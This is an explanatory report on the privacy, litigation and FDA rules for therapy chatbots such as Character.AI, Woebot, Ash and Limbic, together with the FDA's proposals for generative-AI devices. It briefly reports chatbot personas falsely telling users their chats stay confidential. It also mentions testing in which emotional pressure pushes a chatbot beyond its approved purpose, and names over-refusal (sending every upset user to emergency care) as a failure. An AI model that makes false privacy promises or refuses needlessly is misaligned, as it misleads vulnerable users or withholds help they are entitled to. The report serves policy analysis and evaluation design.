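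If a user withdraws consent after training, every remedy is imperfect. The company can retrain the model without the message, which is reliable but expensive. It can apply "unlearning" methods, which try to remove the message's influence but are hard to verify. It can also filter the output, but the memorised text stays in the model. The simplest protection is never to train on what users disclose, which is Dartmouth's rule for Therabot. A small company may not be able to afford to write its own training conversations instead, but it can at least limit training to users who ticked the second box, and wait some weeks before using their messages in case they change their minds.

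European data-protection authorities agreed in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. For it to count as anonymous, its maker has to show that the chance of extracting someone's data is insignificant. US regulators have sometimes required a company to delete a model, a remedy known as algorithmic disgorgement. In 2022 the FTC ordered WW, formerly Weight Watchers, to delete data that its weight-loss app Kurbo had collected from children without proper parental consent, along with any algorithms built with that data.

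In November 2026, the bankrupt maker of Character.AI named a newly formed firm as the bidder for its app, models and users' chats, at $10 million. *What the therapist bot heard* (Rijo, 2026) describes a letter to the court from the Consumer Federation of America, which warned that data brokers and advertising companies could abuse the chats. The federation argued that the models also contain users' conversations, and that there is a precedent for deleting them. It enclosed tests in which the service's five most-used therapist and psychiatrist characters all told a researcher that the conversation was confidential. One replied that everything "stays just between you and me".

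No one at Character.AI wrote that sentence, so it is less clearly a company promise than the wording of BetterHelp's questionnaire. But users had no reason to draw this distinction, and the company allowed characters to present themselves as therapists. A sensible rule would hold chatbot makers to their products' statements about privacy, or require them to prevent such statements.

Some of the chats came from children. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai faces 40 attorneys general over who can buy its users' chats*, reports that users of 2.1 million US accounts gave an age under 18. The state attorneys general want any buyer to respect users' opt-outs. *Keeping Kids Safe* (Nguyen, 2026) reports that the court ordered the appointment of a privacy ombudsman after a group of states urged it to, and that the data-privacy expert Lucy Thompson will advise the court on any sale. The ombudsman can only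 advise, but the court can now weigh an independent opinion alongside the interests of the creditors, who want the highest price.

### How much enforcement has achieved

Chatbot makers have faced many investigations since 2023, but few penalties have lasted. In March 2026, the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* counted OpenAI's annulled fine as the only final GDPR penalty from the period when generative AI was launched to the public. The count excludes the fine against Luka, Replika's maker, which concerns the same months but is still under appeal. If Luka wins, no fine from that period will remain in Europe.

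Temporary orders have changed companies' behaviour more than fines have. Within weeks of the Garante's 2023 block on ChatGPT, OpenAI published a privacy notice, let users opt out of training and added age checks. Luka also introduced its first age check only after the Garante blocked Replika, more than two years before the fine. The Garante has used the same power against the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek, which was still barred from Italy in March 2026. A blocked company loses users and revenue from the first day, whereas a fine comes years later and may not survive an appeal. But a block also cuts off people who rely on the service, and it comes before anyone has fully examined the evidence.

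In September 2025, the US FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and the maker of Character.AI, to explain how their companion chatbots work, including how the companies use and share what people tell the chatbots. Such an inquiry collects information and is not in itself an accusation. The BetterHelp order therefore remains the clearest American guide to what a therapeutic chatbot company may do with users' disclosures, even though it concerns human counselling.

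### Chat logs in court

Even a company that never sells or trains on a message may have to produce it for a court. In 1996, the US Supreme Court recognised a psychotherapist privilege in federal cases, which lets patients keep what they tell a licensed therapist during treatment out of evidence. States have similar rules, with various exceptions. A chatbot has no licence, so conversations with it almost certainly lack this protection unless a legislature or court extends the privilege to them.

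Suppose the person who typed "I drank again last night" is in a custody dispute. The other parent's lawyer could ask the court to order the user to hand over the chat history. The same words spoken to a therapist might be privileged, although some courts make exceptions when a parent's mental health is at issue. The difference is smaller under English law, which gives therapists no general privilege. A judge in England can order a therapist to disclose notes but would normally weigh the patient's privacy first.

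Courts can also order companies to keep or hand over conversations in cases that don't involve the user. In May 2025, a US court hearing the *New York Times*'s copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to keep ChatGPT conversations that users had deleted. The order ended that September, but the court later required OpenAI to hand over 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. Business customers whose contracts barred OpenAI from storing their messages were not affected, so OpenAI would have had no stored conversations to hand over from a therapeutic app with such a contract.

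People confide in chatbots for some of the same reasons that they confide in therapists, which is a good argument for a new legal privilege. But a broad privilege could prevent injured users from getting evidence about other conversations in which the same product failed. A narrower rule could protect a user's own disclosures to a purpose-built therapeutic chatbot while allowing courts to examine anonymised logs when the maker's conduct is in question. Extending that rule to general-purpose chatbots would be harder, because a single chat history may mix emotional disclosures with everyday requests and plans to commit a crime.

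### Privacy against monitoring for safety

Therabot's safety record depended on staff who read every message, which left its users little privacy. A company that reads no messages protects its users' privacy but won't notice when one of them is in danger.

Software can reduce the number of conversations that staff need to read. Suppose that 1 conversation in 1,000 involves a real crisis, and that a classifier detects 90% of these but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. In 100,000 conversations, it would flag 90 real crises and raise 999 false alarms. Staff would read only 1,089 conversations, but about eleven in twelve would be false alarms, and ten real crises would go unread. A more sensitive classifier would find some of those ten, but would usually raise many more false alarms.

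Monitoring may also discourage the disclosures it is meant to detect. Someone who fears a visit from the police may stop mentioning suicide, or switch to a chatbot that promises secrecy. How often this happens is unclear.

European law does not settle the conflict. The GDPR lets a company use health data without consent to protect someone's life, but only if the person is physically or legally incapable of consenting. This exception may cover a user who has stopped replying after an overdose, but it hardly justifies scanning everyone's messages every day. UK law has a further, conditional exception for safeguarding children and adults at risk. Most companies would do better to ask for explicit consent at the start and explain who may read a flagged message and whom they might contact.

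Regulators sometimes ask for more monitoring. The Garante faulted Luka for collecting more data than it needed, because children were among its users, but also for not analysing conversations well enough to spot those children. Luka could meet both demands if its software looked only for signs of age and kept nothing else, but not if it kept the results as a profile of each user.

The best compromise is to separate safety monitoring from every other use of the data. Only trained safety staff should see flagged conversations, the company should delete them after a fixed period unless a case is still open, and nobody should use them for advertising or training. The amount of human review should also depend on what the staff can do. Review may save a life if the company has clinicians on duty who can telephone the user. If nobody can respond, it mostly adds to the number of people who know the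 user's secrets, and the app should automatically show a helpline number instead.

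## Woebot and Ash: when a US coaching app becomes a medical device

A US company usually needs the FDA's permission to market a chatbot as treatment, but not to market it as a wellness product. Woebot Health tried to get permission for a rule-based therapy chatbot and closed its app in June 2025. The next month, Slingshot AI launched Ash, an LLM chatbot that it now describes as a wellness product and still offers in the United States.

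### Why Woebot closed

Woebot started on Facebook Messenger in 2017 and guided people through conversations based on CBT. In 2021 the FDA gave the company a Breakthrough Device designation for WB001, a treatment for postpartum depression, according to HLTH's *Woebot Health Is Shutting Down Its App* (2025). This designation brings closer contact with FDA reviewers and a faster review, but not permission to sell. The public used a separate, nonprescription app. Woebot acknowledged in the Digital Medicine Society's *Woebot Case Study* that the FDA had not evaluated, cleared or approved its versions for adults, adolescents or maternal health.

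Woebot's founder, Alison Darcy, told the health news site STAT that the closure was due to the cost and difficulty of meeting the FDA's requirements for authorisation (Aguilar, 2025, *What a therapy bot shutdown says about AI regulation*). Both had been problems even before the company started working out how to add generative AI. An LLM version raised another problem, because the FDA had not explained how developers should test and validate such products. STAT's *Why a pioneering therapy chatbot shut down* (2025) adds Darcy's view that AI is moving faster than the FDA can regulate it. Darcy kept a team of nine to build something new that will avoid the FDA.

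This account explains why Woebot gave up on authorisation better than it explains why the company shut down the existing app. Darcy did not say that the FDA had ordered it off the market, and the company had offered unreviewed versions for years. Perhaps the app was mainly groundwork for an authorised treatment and lost its purpose when that plan failed. Competition from ChatGPT, which could hold a much freer conversation, probably contributed too.

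Authorisation would not have guaranteed enough revenue to survive. Pear Therapeutics obtained it for apps that treat addiction and insomnia, but went bankrupt in 2023 after too few insurers agreed to pay for them.

### How Slingshot presents Ash

Slingshot AI first marketed Ash as therapy. Its launch press release, *Slingshot Launches Ash, the First AI Designed for Therapy*, announced $93 million in total funding and 50,000 test users. The company said it had trained its model on a large collection of behavioural-health data, covering CBT, motivational interviewing and dozens of other approaches. Its chief executive, Daniel Cahn, promised that Ash would "take you on a therapeutic journey".

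Four months later, Slingshot's psychologist Derrick Hull described Ash to the FDA's advisers as a wellbeing app for daily struggles such as stress and relationships. Hull argued that people turn to generative AI because they cannot get care, and that a well-designed chatbot can help them at low risk. Hull said the FDA's existing policy on wellness products already dealt with the main risks, so the advisers should confirm that generative wellness products can count as low risk and should not recommend overly prescriptive new rules. Slingshot also cited the FDA's relaxed policy on digital health during the COVID-19 pandemic as proof that light regulation can promote innovation without harming health.

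Hull's slides compare Ash with an unnamed AI "not designed for wellbeing". In one example, a user who has lost a job and a partner asks for the tallest building in Chicago. The other AI names the Willis Tower and gives its height, while Ash asks whether the user is thinking about self-harm. In another, a user with obsessive-compulsive disorder asks how to keep washing their hands on a trip. The other AI suggests packing wipes and planning stops, which could reinforce the compulsion, while Ash first asks how the user has coped with travel before.

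Slingshot chose these examples, so they are weak evidence of how often Ash gets such conversations right. But they show that the company expects people with serious disorders, and people who may be suicidal, to use a product meant for daily struggles. Those safeguards make it harder to argue that the users have only mild problems. Treating them as proof that Ash is a medical device would be perverse, though, because a company could then protect its wellness status by removing them.

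John Torous, who sits on the advisory committee, asked how Slingshot separates wellness from medical use. According to the FDA's summary of the meeting, Hull replied that Ash repeatedly tells users it cannot diagnose them and must be paired with professional care. That condition is awkward because Slingshot justifies Ash partly by the number of people who get no support at all.

Ash was still available in the United States in late October 2026, under "Health & Fitness" in Apple's App Store. Slingshot AI describes Ash there as "built from the ground up for mental health" and offers "professional guidance", but also states that Ash gives no medical advice or diagnosis and is not for crises. The company reports that 91% of people who talk to Ash at least a few times a week made progress towards their goals or met them. That figure leaves out people who stopped using Ash, and it has no comparison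 group.

Slingshot withdrew Ash from the UK in January 2026, fearing that the app broke the rules there. Aguilar (2026), in *FDA clears AI to detect 14 conditions from CT. What's next?*, notes that UK law leaves makers little room to avoid medical device rules by calling something a wellness product.

### The legal test, step by step

The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act defines a medical device as a product intended to diagnose a disease or other condition, or to cure, mitigate, treat or prevent disease. The definition also covers products intended to affect "the structure or any function of the body" without working like a drug. Under this definition alone, a bedtime coach for healthy people could be a device, because sleep is a function of the body.

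The next step is to establish the intended use. The FDA looks for the objective intent of whoever is legally responsible for the product's labelling, according to its *Executive Summary for the Digital Health Advisory Committee Meeting* (2025). It considers design and distribution as well as claims, so a disclaimer is only one piece of evidence. Calling Ash "the first AI designed for therapy" suggests that it is for treatment, but selling it without a prescription as a fitness app suggests the opposite. The current version also asks users to fill in a weekly "Health Score". A score for general wellbeing would fit Slingshot's description of Ash, but a score for symptoms of depression would be evidence of a medical purpose.

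In 2016, Congress removed some software from the definition. Software is not a device if its maker intends it "for maintaining or encouraging a healthy lifestyle" and it is unrelated to diagnosing, preventing or treating a disease or condition. Because this exclusion is law, the FDA can't cancel it by changing its policy. The exclusion doesn't depend on how risky the software is.

Some software meets the definition of a device but poses so little risk that the FDA chooses not to enforce the rules. One of the agency's examples is an app that offers a "skill of the day" to people with a diagnosed psychiatric condition when they feel more anxious. The FDA can withdraw this enforcement discretion without Congress, which makes it easier to reverse than the exclusion.

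If neither the exclusion nor enforcement discretion applies, the product's risk determines its class. Class I devices carry the lowest risk. Their makers must follow general controls, such as registering the product and reporting injuries, but they can usually sell it without prior review. Class II devices may also need special controls, for example clinical data or particular warnings. Class III contains the devices with the highest risk. Makers that need the FDA's permission before selling a device have three main routes:

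| Route | Which devices it suits | What the maker has to show |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) | Low to moderate risk, with a similar device already legally on sale | The new device is as safe and effective as the existing one |
| De Novo | Low to moderate risk, with no similar device on sale | Controls can provide reasonable assurance that this new type of device is safe and effective |
| Premarket approval | High risk | The device is safe and effective on its own evidence, without relying on a similar one |

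A successful De Novo application also lets later companies cite the newly authorised device as the similar device in a 510(k). The first company's spending therefore lowers its competitors' costs, which may be part of why Woebot found the process so unattractive.

The evidence is expensive to produce. For a mental-health device, the FDA typically expects a randomised trial against a sham app or other control that matches the product in everything except the therapeutic element. A company that chooses a sham app has to design it and keep participants using it. Most of the devices authorised so far require a prescription, and a company that wants to sell directly to the public must show that people can use its product safely without a prescriber.

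By November 2025 the FDA had authorised fewer than twenty digital mental-health devices. According to *Is AI Therapy FDA Approved?* (Moen, 2026), a tracker run by an app maker, the FDA's list of AI-enabled devices of all kinds had grown to 1,614 by September 2026 but still included no generative AI product for a mental-health condition. In July 2026 the FDA cleared Motivista, a prescription app for the negative symptoms of schizophrenia, such as loss of motivation, but it is not a conversational AI.

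### What the January 2026 guidances changed

On 6 January 2026 the FDA replaced its guidance on wellness products and on clinical decision support (software that helps with medical decisions). FDA commissioner Marty Makary said the decision-support guidance would "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". Neither document made much difference to therapeutic chatbots.

Under the main change in the FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), a wearable that estimates blood pressure without piercing the skin, such as a watch or ring, can now count as a wellness product if it meets several conditions. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products* (2026) notes that the guidance does not specifically address products that use AI.

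A coaching app therefore faces much the same test as before. Its maker may make general health claims about areas such as weight, fitness, stress, self-esteem and sleep, provided they mention no disease. The maker may also link a healthy lifestyle to a chronic condition if the link is generally accepted and the claim says only that the lifestyle "may help to reduce the risk of" the condition or "may help living well with" it. For example, the FDA accepts the claim that an app which records sleep, work and exercise "may help living well with anxiety", but an app that "helps treat an anxiety disorder" is outside the policy.

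The product must also be low risk. The FDA rules out anything invasive or implanted, and any technology that may endanger people "if specific regulatory controls are not applied". Its examples include lasers, sunlamps and brain stimulators, but no chatbots. It also recommends considering whether it already regulates products of the same type, and it does regulate software that delivers behavioural therapy. The FDA could reasonably conclude from this wording that an LLM counsellor is not low risk. Slingshot assumes that Ash is low risk, and can act on that assumption because makers of wellness products do not have to ask the FDA first.

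Under one passage of the FDA's guidance, a product loses wellness status if its advertising, user interface or functions refer to specific diseases or give guidance on treatment. The FDA probably had wearables in mind, because the passage follows a discussion of sensors, and applying it to every app would contradict the permission to mention anxiety. If it did apply to chatbots, LLM products could have particular trouble complying. The maker of a rule-based chatbot could edit the script, but the maker of an LLM chatbot could not be sure that the product would never name a disorder or comment on someone's medication.

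The other guidance, the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), helps makers of software for clinicians. The law excludes some of this software from the device definition, but only if it supports a health care professional who can independently review the basis for its recommendations, as the law firm Hooper Lundy explains. The FDA now also declines to enforce the device rules against some software that gives a clinician a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate. Neither provision covers a chatbot that advises patients directly. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) concludes that the revision is not a fundamental move towards deregulation.

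### One drinking coach under three descriptions

Suppose a company has built an LLM chatbot that helps people drink less but has not decided how to advertise it. The software will be the same whatever the company chooses.

| What the company claims | Likely legal status | What the FDA requires before sale |
|---|---|---|
| "Drink less, sleep better and live a healthier life" | Not a device, because it encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to disease | Nothing |
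| "Daily motivation for people recovering from addiction" | May be a device, but under enforcement discretion | Nothing, while the policy lasts |
| "Treats alcohol use disorder" | A device, probably in class II | Permission to sell, probably by the De Novo route and with a clinical trial |

The lifestyle claim is the safest for the company. Drinking isn't on the FDA's list of wellness topics, but sleep is, and Congress's exclusion covers healthy lifestyles in general. If the company added that drinking less "may help reduce the risk of high blood pressure", the app would depend on enforcement discretion instead of the exclusion, though little would change in practice.

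The recovery claim comes from the FDA's own examples. The agency does not enforce device rules against software that gives people recovering from addiction educational information, reminders or motivational guidance. This policy clearly covers an app that sends an encouraging message every morning. It is much less clear that it covers an LLM, which may also answer a user's question about stopping their medication.

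The treatment claim requires the FDA's permission, and the company should expect to need De Novo. To use the 510(k) route, it could compare its chatbot to reSET, Pear's app for substance use disorder, which the FDA authorised in 2017, but the two differ in both technology and purpose. reSET delivered prepared lessons to patients under a clinician's supervision, and its authorised use excluded people whose only problem was alcohol, whereas the company's chatbot would use an LLM to treat those people. If the FDA decided that no set of controls could make the chatbot safe enough, the company would need premarket approval.

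These rules can leave the most people at risk with the least oversight. If 200,000 people download the lifestyle version and 5% of them drink so heavily that stopping suddenly would be dangerous, 10,000 people are at risk with no clinician involved. If doctors prescribe the treatment version to 3,000 patients, and all of them are equally dependent on alcohol, the unreviewed version still reaches more than three times as many people at risk.

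The wellness claim also gives the company an incentive to avoid medical guidance, even when it would make users safer. When a daily heavy drinker says they are stopping tonight, the safest reply is to warn them about sudden withdrawal and advise them to speak to a doctor first. Because this is medical guidance about a specific condition, a cautious lawyer might want the wellness version to avoid the subject, even though a cautious doctor would want it to give the warning every time.

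### Whether the wellness line protects users

Diana Zuckerman, who heads the National Center for Health Research, a nonprofit think tank, told the FDA's advisers that the distinction between wellness tools and mental-health devices is flawed. The two overlap, and a vulnerable user can move quickly from a mild problem to a crisis. Zuckerman, a former therapist, also doubted that people who avoid therapy would pay attention to warnings. Her criticism is hard to address with a better label, because nobody checks whether the person who read it is still well a month later.

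Joe Braidwood, who made the wellness chatbot Yara AI, came to a similar conclusion. He launched it in 2024 and closed it the following year (Lazzaro, 2025, *The creator of an AI therapy app shut it down*). *AI Mental Health App Shuts Down, Citing Safety Concerns* (Behavioral Health Business, 2025) quotes him as saying that when someone truly vulnerable reaches out, AI becomes "Not just inadequate. Dangerous." This is one founder's judgement, not a measured rate of harm, but he had no commercial reason to exaggerate the danger.

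Defenders of the current boundary between coaching apps and medical devices reply that device rules would take useful tools away from people who have nothing else. Someone who wants help with a stressful week does not need a product tested in a depression trial, and few companies could afford such a trial for an app that costs little or nothing. Karin Andrea Stephan, who runs the chatbot company Earkick, told Fortune (2025) that millions of people already use these tools and are "not going back".

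Woebot's closure supports part of this argument, because it shows that the cost of authorisation can be too high even for a well-known company with years of experience. But Woebot was seeking permission to treat a disease, and the FDA had not required that permission for a low-risk wellness app. Authorisation is also not always a sign of strong evidence. The advocacy group Public Citizen told the advisers that the FDA had authorised a computer game for attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder that showed little, if any, effectiveness against most of the disorder's symptoms.

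The outcome for the two companies is a better argument against the line between coaching apps and medical devices than against device regulation itself. Woebot, which used scripted replies, has closed, while Ash, which does not, remains on sale because its maker claims less for it. A rule based mainly on claims rewards careful advertising, even if the product is no safer.

A lighter form of device regulation could reduce this problem. The FDA already exempts some class II devices from 510(k) review before sale, though their makers must still follow special controls. It could treat open-ended LLM chatbots for emotional support the same way. Their makers would have to test a crisis protocol, describe the product's limits and report serious injuries, but would not have to prove that the chatbot cures a condition. Simple trackers and scripted reminders could stay outside the rules. This approach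 would cost far less than the route Woebot attempted, but it would also provide less evidence of whether the chatbots work.

The FDA could probably do this for chatbots that now depend on its enforcement discretion. It would be harder for a chatbot that its maker offers purely for a healthy lifestyle, because the exclusion applies however risky the software is. The FDA would have to show from the product's design or marketing that its real purpose was medical, or Congress would have to change the law. The agency's advisers have since recommended safeguards for generative AI devices, but these would not automatically apply to software that is not a device.

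### Where general-purpose chatbots fit

The same problem is larger for general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT because they account for most of the use. The committee's chair, Ami Bhatt, said at the start of the November 2025 meeting that it would not focus on broadly available AI tools. Orygen, an Australian youth mental-health organisation, described a mismatch between how makers design mental-health apps and how young people look for support, which is mostly through ChatGPT.

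OpenAI knows that some people use ChatGPT as a therapist. That knowledge alone is weak evidence that it intends ChatGPT to treat disease, so the device rules usually do not apply. Likewise, a manufacturer that knows customers use its notebooks as mood diaries does not necessarily intend the notebooks to treat disease.

The comparison becomes less convincing when the chatbot itself offers treatment. In another of Slingshot's examples, a user asks whether the AI can act like a therapist. The unnamed AI says yes and lists CBT techniques, exposure planning and safety plans among the things it can do, but adds that it is not licensed. Ash answers that it is not a therapist, so the product with no declared mental-health purpose made the more medical offer. A single unplanned reply would prove little, but a regulator could treat such replies as evidence of intended use, particularly if the company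 knew about them and left them in place.

Dedicated health features provide stronger evidence. In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in the United States, which gives advice based on users' medical records. According to Pye's *ChatGPT Health likely to be regulated as 'medical device' in the UK* (2026), OpenAI held the feature back in the UK and the EU while it worked through additional compliance measures. The US exclusions and device rules apply to individual software functions, so the FDA could regulate one medical feature of a general assistant without treating the whole assistant as a device.

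That would still leave ordinary conversations outside the rules. Therabot's developer, Nicholas Jacobson, warned in his slides for the same FDA meeting, *An Academic Perspective on Developing & Regulating Generative AI for Mental Health*, that outright bans suppress clinical development while leaving unregulated companion chatbots untouched. Strict device rules that cover only purpose-built apps could have a similar but milder effect, because if Ash had to close, its users could send the same messages to ChatGPT.

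## The FDA's proposals for generative AI devices

The FDA has not written rules specifically for medical devices that use generative AI. In November 2025 it asked its outside advisers what a company should have to prove before selling an LLM as a treatment for depression. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper on all kinds of generative AI devices. By the end of that month it had let one company offer AI therapy to Medicare patients without authorising the product first.

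### What the advisers recommended

The FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee met online on 6 November 2025 to discuss a hypothetical product, described in the FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025). The product was an LLM therapist that a clinician would prescribe to an adult with major depression who was not in therapy, to use alone at home. The hypothetical patient was often tearful because of stress and had consistently refused therapy, but was willing to try software.

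The advisers thought this product could bring treatment to people sooner, especially in rural areas. They wanted a clinician to assess the patient first, because substance use or a metabolic condition can look like depression. An underactive thyroid, for instance, can cause tiredness and low mood, and a chatbot cannot do the blood test needed to detect it. The patient and clinician should also agree beforehand on what to do if the symptoms get worse.

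The committee wanted trials that used a stronger comparison than a waiting list and excluded as few people as possible. It wanted the maker to measure both PHQ-9 scores and how well patients cope with daily life, and to report how often the product misses signs of danger. The average score for several hundred patients may look good even if the chatbot fails to recognise five of 50 suicidal users. Clinicians would oversee the product when testing began, and their role would be reduced in stages.

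After release, the maker would watch for changes in performance, excessive use and drift from the approved purpose. Patients and clinicians would need a clear way to report harm, and the prescriber should be able to see how the patient uses the product. The label would state that the therapist is an AI and warn against overuse. It would also explain who may prescribe the product and for what, how the maker tested it, what it costs, what happens to the data and where to turn in a crisis. Several advisers wanted the label to name the foundation model.

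The FDA then asked about wider uses, all of which the committee considered riskier.

| Wider use | Evidence the advisers wanted | Safeguards and monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Over the counter, for people already diagnosed with depression | Results as good as under supervision, and long-term safety data; mild depression only | Checks on the diagnosis and the user's identity, and a clear route to human help |
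| Over the counter, diagnosing and treating depression without a clinician | Close agreement with clinicians' diagnoses, proven ways to rule out other causes, and extensive randomised trials | The product stops or hands over when it is uncertain or the risk is high |
| The same, for several conditions related to sadness | A very high standard of proof, including validated biological or behavioural markers and long-term research | Close monitoring in ordinary use, with several layers of assessment |
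| People aged 21 or under | Large controlled trials run by specialists, with versions designed for each age group | Continuous clinical oversight, limits on use and data returned to the prescriber |

For young people, the advisers also recommended educating the family and giving prescribers special training. They were very uncomfortable with any version that a young person could use without a prescription. They discussed labelling for the over-the-counter products in much less detail, although a label matters more when no prescriber is there to explain it.

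Nicholas Jacobson, who led the development of Therabot, warned the committee against rules that tie a product to one diagnosis or to a prescription. People with depression often have anxiety too, so a product for depression alone would suit few patients. His warning is compatible with the committee's low opinion of a product for several conditions, because that product would also have diagnosed people without a clinician. The committee was not asked about a product that treats overlapping problems in someone a clinician has already assessed, which would presumably be much safer.

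### Two measures of risk

The FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* on 18 August 2026. It is a discussion paper, not draft or final guidance. It changes no policy and creates no duties for companies, and the FDA left open whether it has the legal power to do everything the paper describes. After a similar paper on AI in 2019, the agency took several years to issue its main guidance documents, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

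The FDA suggests judging risk by how independently the software acts and how much harm could follow if someone relied on a wrong output. The least independent software gives information, such as a score for someone's risk of heart disease, without pointing to any particular action. At successively higher levels of independence, software directs a person towards an action, acts under a clinician's supervision, and finally acts alone.

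Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) gives some of the FDA's examples of how risk varies. Suggesting hydrocortisone cream for poison ivy is low risk, but advising someone with chest pain whether to go to hospital is high risk, even though both are only advice. Similarly, prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed throat infection without supervision is less risky than starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke without supervision.

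A therapy chatbot and a habit coach might sit on the axes like this:

| What the software does | How independently it acts | Harm if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Suggests a regular bedtime to a healthy adult | Gives mild direction | Limited |
| Tells a user to stop drinking tonight | Directs an action | Severe if the user is dependent on alcohol |
| Delivers CBT while a clinician supervises | Acts under supervision | Depends on the patient and on how fast the clinician can respond |
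| Treats depression with no clinician involved | Acts alone | Severe if it misses a suicidal user |

A maker would have to test whole conversations because a chatbot's advice can become more directive as they go on. The drinking coach may begin by mentioning that some people choose two alcohol-free days a week, then help the user pick the days, and end by telling them not to drink at all. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) notes that a reply can become more directive as it becomes more personal and specific, even without words such as "should". Adding "talk to your doctor" may not make the reply less directive.

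The axes apply only to software that is already a medical device, so they don't cover a coaching chatbot sold purely to promote a healthy lifestyle. Covington also points out that the FDA has not explained how the axes map to the existing device classes, so a company still cannot use them to work out what evidence it needs.

### Testing a chatbot like a trainee clinician

The FDA is considering assessing generative devices in a similar way to doctors, who are tested on a range of skills, supervised in early practice and checked again later. Nobody can list everything a user might type, just as examiners can't test a doctor on every patient they might meet. Makers would test the finished product, because instructions and filters can make it behave quite differently from the underlying foundation model.

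The FDA calls the first stage benchmarking, and Innolitics lists ten skills that this stage might test. For a therapy chatbot, testers could write conversations in which a user slowly becomes more hopeless, and count the messages before the chatbot responds to the danger. They could also use emotional pressure to push it beyond its approved purpose, or send the same message many times in different wording and dialects. A chatbot that refuses too much would also fail. Sending everyone who sounds upset to an emergency department can cause needless anxiety and make people less willing to confide in the chatbot.

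The maker would set the pass marks beforehand, and people independent of both the maker and the model's supplier would grade the answers. An LLM could do the grading if it were also independent of both. The tests also need to stay private, or at least change often, because public test questions may be in the model's training data.

Clinical confirmation comes next, with real users or realistic cases. The FDA lists five approaches: testing on old patient data, running the device silently alongside normal care, using trained actors, asking clinicians to judge real cases, and conducting a prospective study, possibly a randomised trial. Giese (2026), in *Early Lessons on What It Takes to Get a Generative AI-Enabled Medical*, argues that the first two approaches do not work for a conversational device, because if the chatbot had replied differently from the therapist, the patient would have said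 something different next.

Giese, a partner at Innolitics, which helps companies through FDA review, describes a study in Nature Medicine by Limbic, which makes the CBT app in the workbook trial. The study randomised 227 people with concerns such as low mood or worry to one session with a human CBT therapist, an LLM alone, or the same LLM inside Limbic's own software. That software screens each message for risk, writes instructions for the LLM and checks its draft before the user receives it. Twenty-two clinicians rated the transcripts without knowing who had conducted each session. Sessions with Limbic's software averaged 4.5 out of 6, against 3.2 for the LLMs alone, and also scored higher than sessions with human therapists. About three-quarters of the AI-led sessions scored as high as the top tenth of human sessions.

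This is impressive evidence of technique, but it doesn't show that patients recover. Examinations are useful for human therapists partly because many trials have shown that the treatment they learn to deliver helps people. It is much less certain that a chatbot with good technique will help them. Limbic's CBT app relieved symptoms no better than a workbook, so a company could pass a demanding test of competence with a product that is no more effective than a much cheaper one.

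The FDA has also asked what standard a device should meet. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the options include a panel of clinicians, ordinary clinical performance, and the care a patient would get without the device, which may be none. The committee's imaginary patient refuses therapy, so it is realistic to measure the device's benefit against no treatment. But that comparison would not justify a chatbot handling suicidal messages worse than a therapist would.

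### Controlling changes to the model

A US device maker normally needs new permission for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. To avoid repeated applications, the maker can submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes future changes and the tests they must pass. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. The agency accepted the first such plans around 2020, before Congress had expressly provided for them.

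A therapy chatbot's plan might allow a newer version of its foundation model if the product misses no more crises than before in 2,000 test conversations. The plan would not cover a new function, such as advice about medication, or an upgrade like Tessa's. The system seems workable for limited, planned changes, but Hall Render notes that changes to generative systems are often hard to specify in advance.

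Changes by the supplier are harder to control. A foundation-model company may alter its model without consulting the firms that build on it, and eventually retires old versions. A chatbot maker can negotiate advance notice and the right to stay on one version for a time. It can also run the same tests every night to catch unannounced changes. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA is considering controls ranging from a note in the maker's own records to authorisation before the change takes effect.

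In Limbic's study, researchers tested four foundation models. The models' scores differed when they worked alone but were similar inside Limbic's software. Strong controls around a model may therefore make it easier to replace. But similar average ratings do not prove that the models fail equally often in rare emergencies, so each replacement would still need its own safety tests.

The FDA is also considering a confidential file for each foundation model. A supplier could voluntarily use it to tell the agency how it built the model, where the training data came from, how the model fails on health questions and how much notice the supplier gives before updates. Device makers could refer to the file with the supplier's permission. The file would not authorise the model for any medical use, and the device maker would still have to prove that its own product was safe.

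This would save work, but it could leave a chatbot maker responsible for weaknesses that only the FDA and the supplier know about. Suppliers may also choose not to take part. The FDA acknowledges that suppliers have "limited incentive to disclose", and a company that earns little from medical devices has even less.

### UpDoc and the lack of an authorised AI therapist

On 23 December 2025 the FDA gave narrow 510(k) clearance to UpDoc, a device with an AI voice agent that talks to patients. Innolitics describes the product as a conversational interface to a fixed protocol, supervised by a clinician. In such a device, an LLM might collect a patient's readings and explain the next step, while clinician-approved rules determine what that step is.

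UpDoc is therefore a weak precedent for AI therapy. A company can separate a conversation about a dose from the decision about the dose, but in psychotherapy the conversation is the treatment. The nearest equivalent would be a chatbot that uses an LLM to understand the user and then chooses from approved replies, but this design would lose much of an LLM's appeal.

By September 2026, the FDA had not authorised any generative AI device for a mental-health condition. Some patients could still use one because the agency had agreed not to enforce its authorisation requirement.

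### TEMPO: treatment before authorisation

The FDA announced the TEMPO pilot (Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes) in December 2025. It is tied to ACCESS, a Medicare programme that makes regular payments, linked to patients' results, for managing a chronic condition. Under the FDA's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot*, a company may supply an unauthorised device for care provided through ACCESS. If the company offers the same device for the same purpose elsewhere, the normal rules apply.

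The agency plans to select up to about ten makers in each of four areas, one of which is depression and anxiety. Each maker must have a US company and keep its device records in the country. The device must support outpatient treatment under a clinician's supervision and must not pose a potential for serious risk. The maker must show that the device is adequately safe and could plausibly help.

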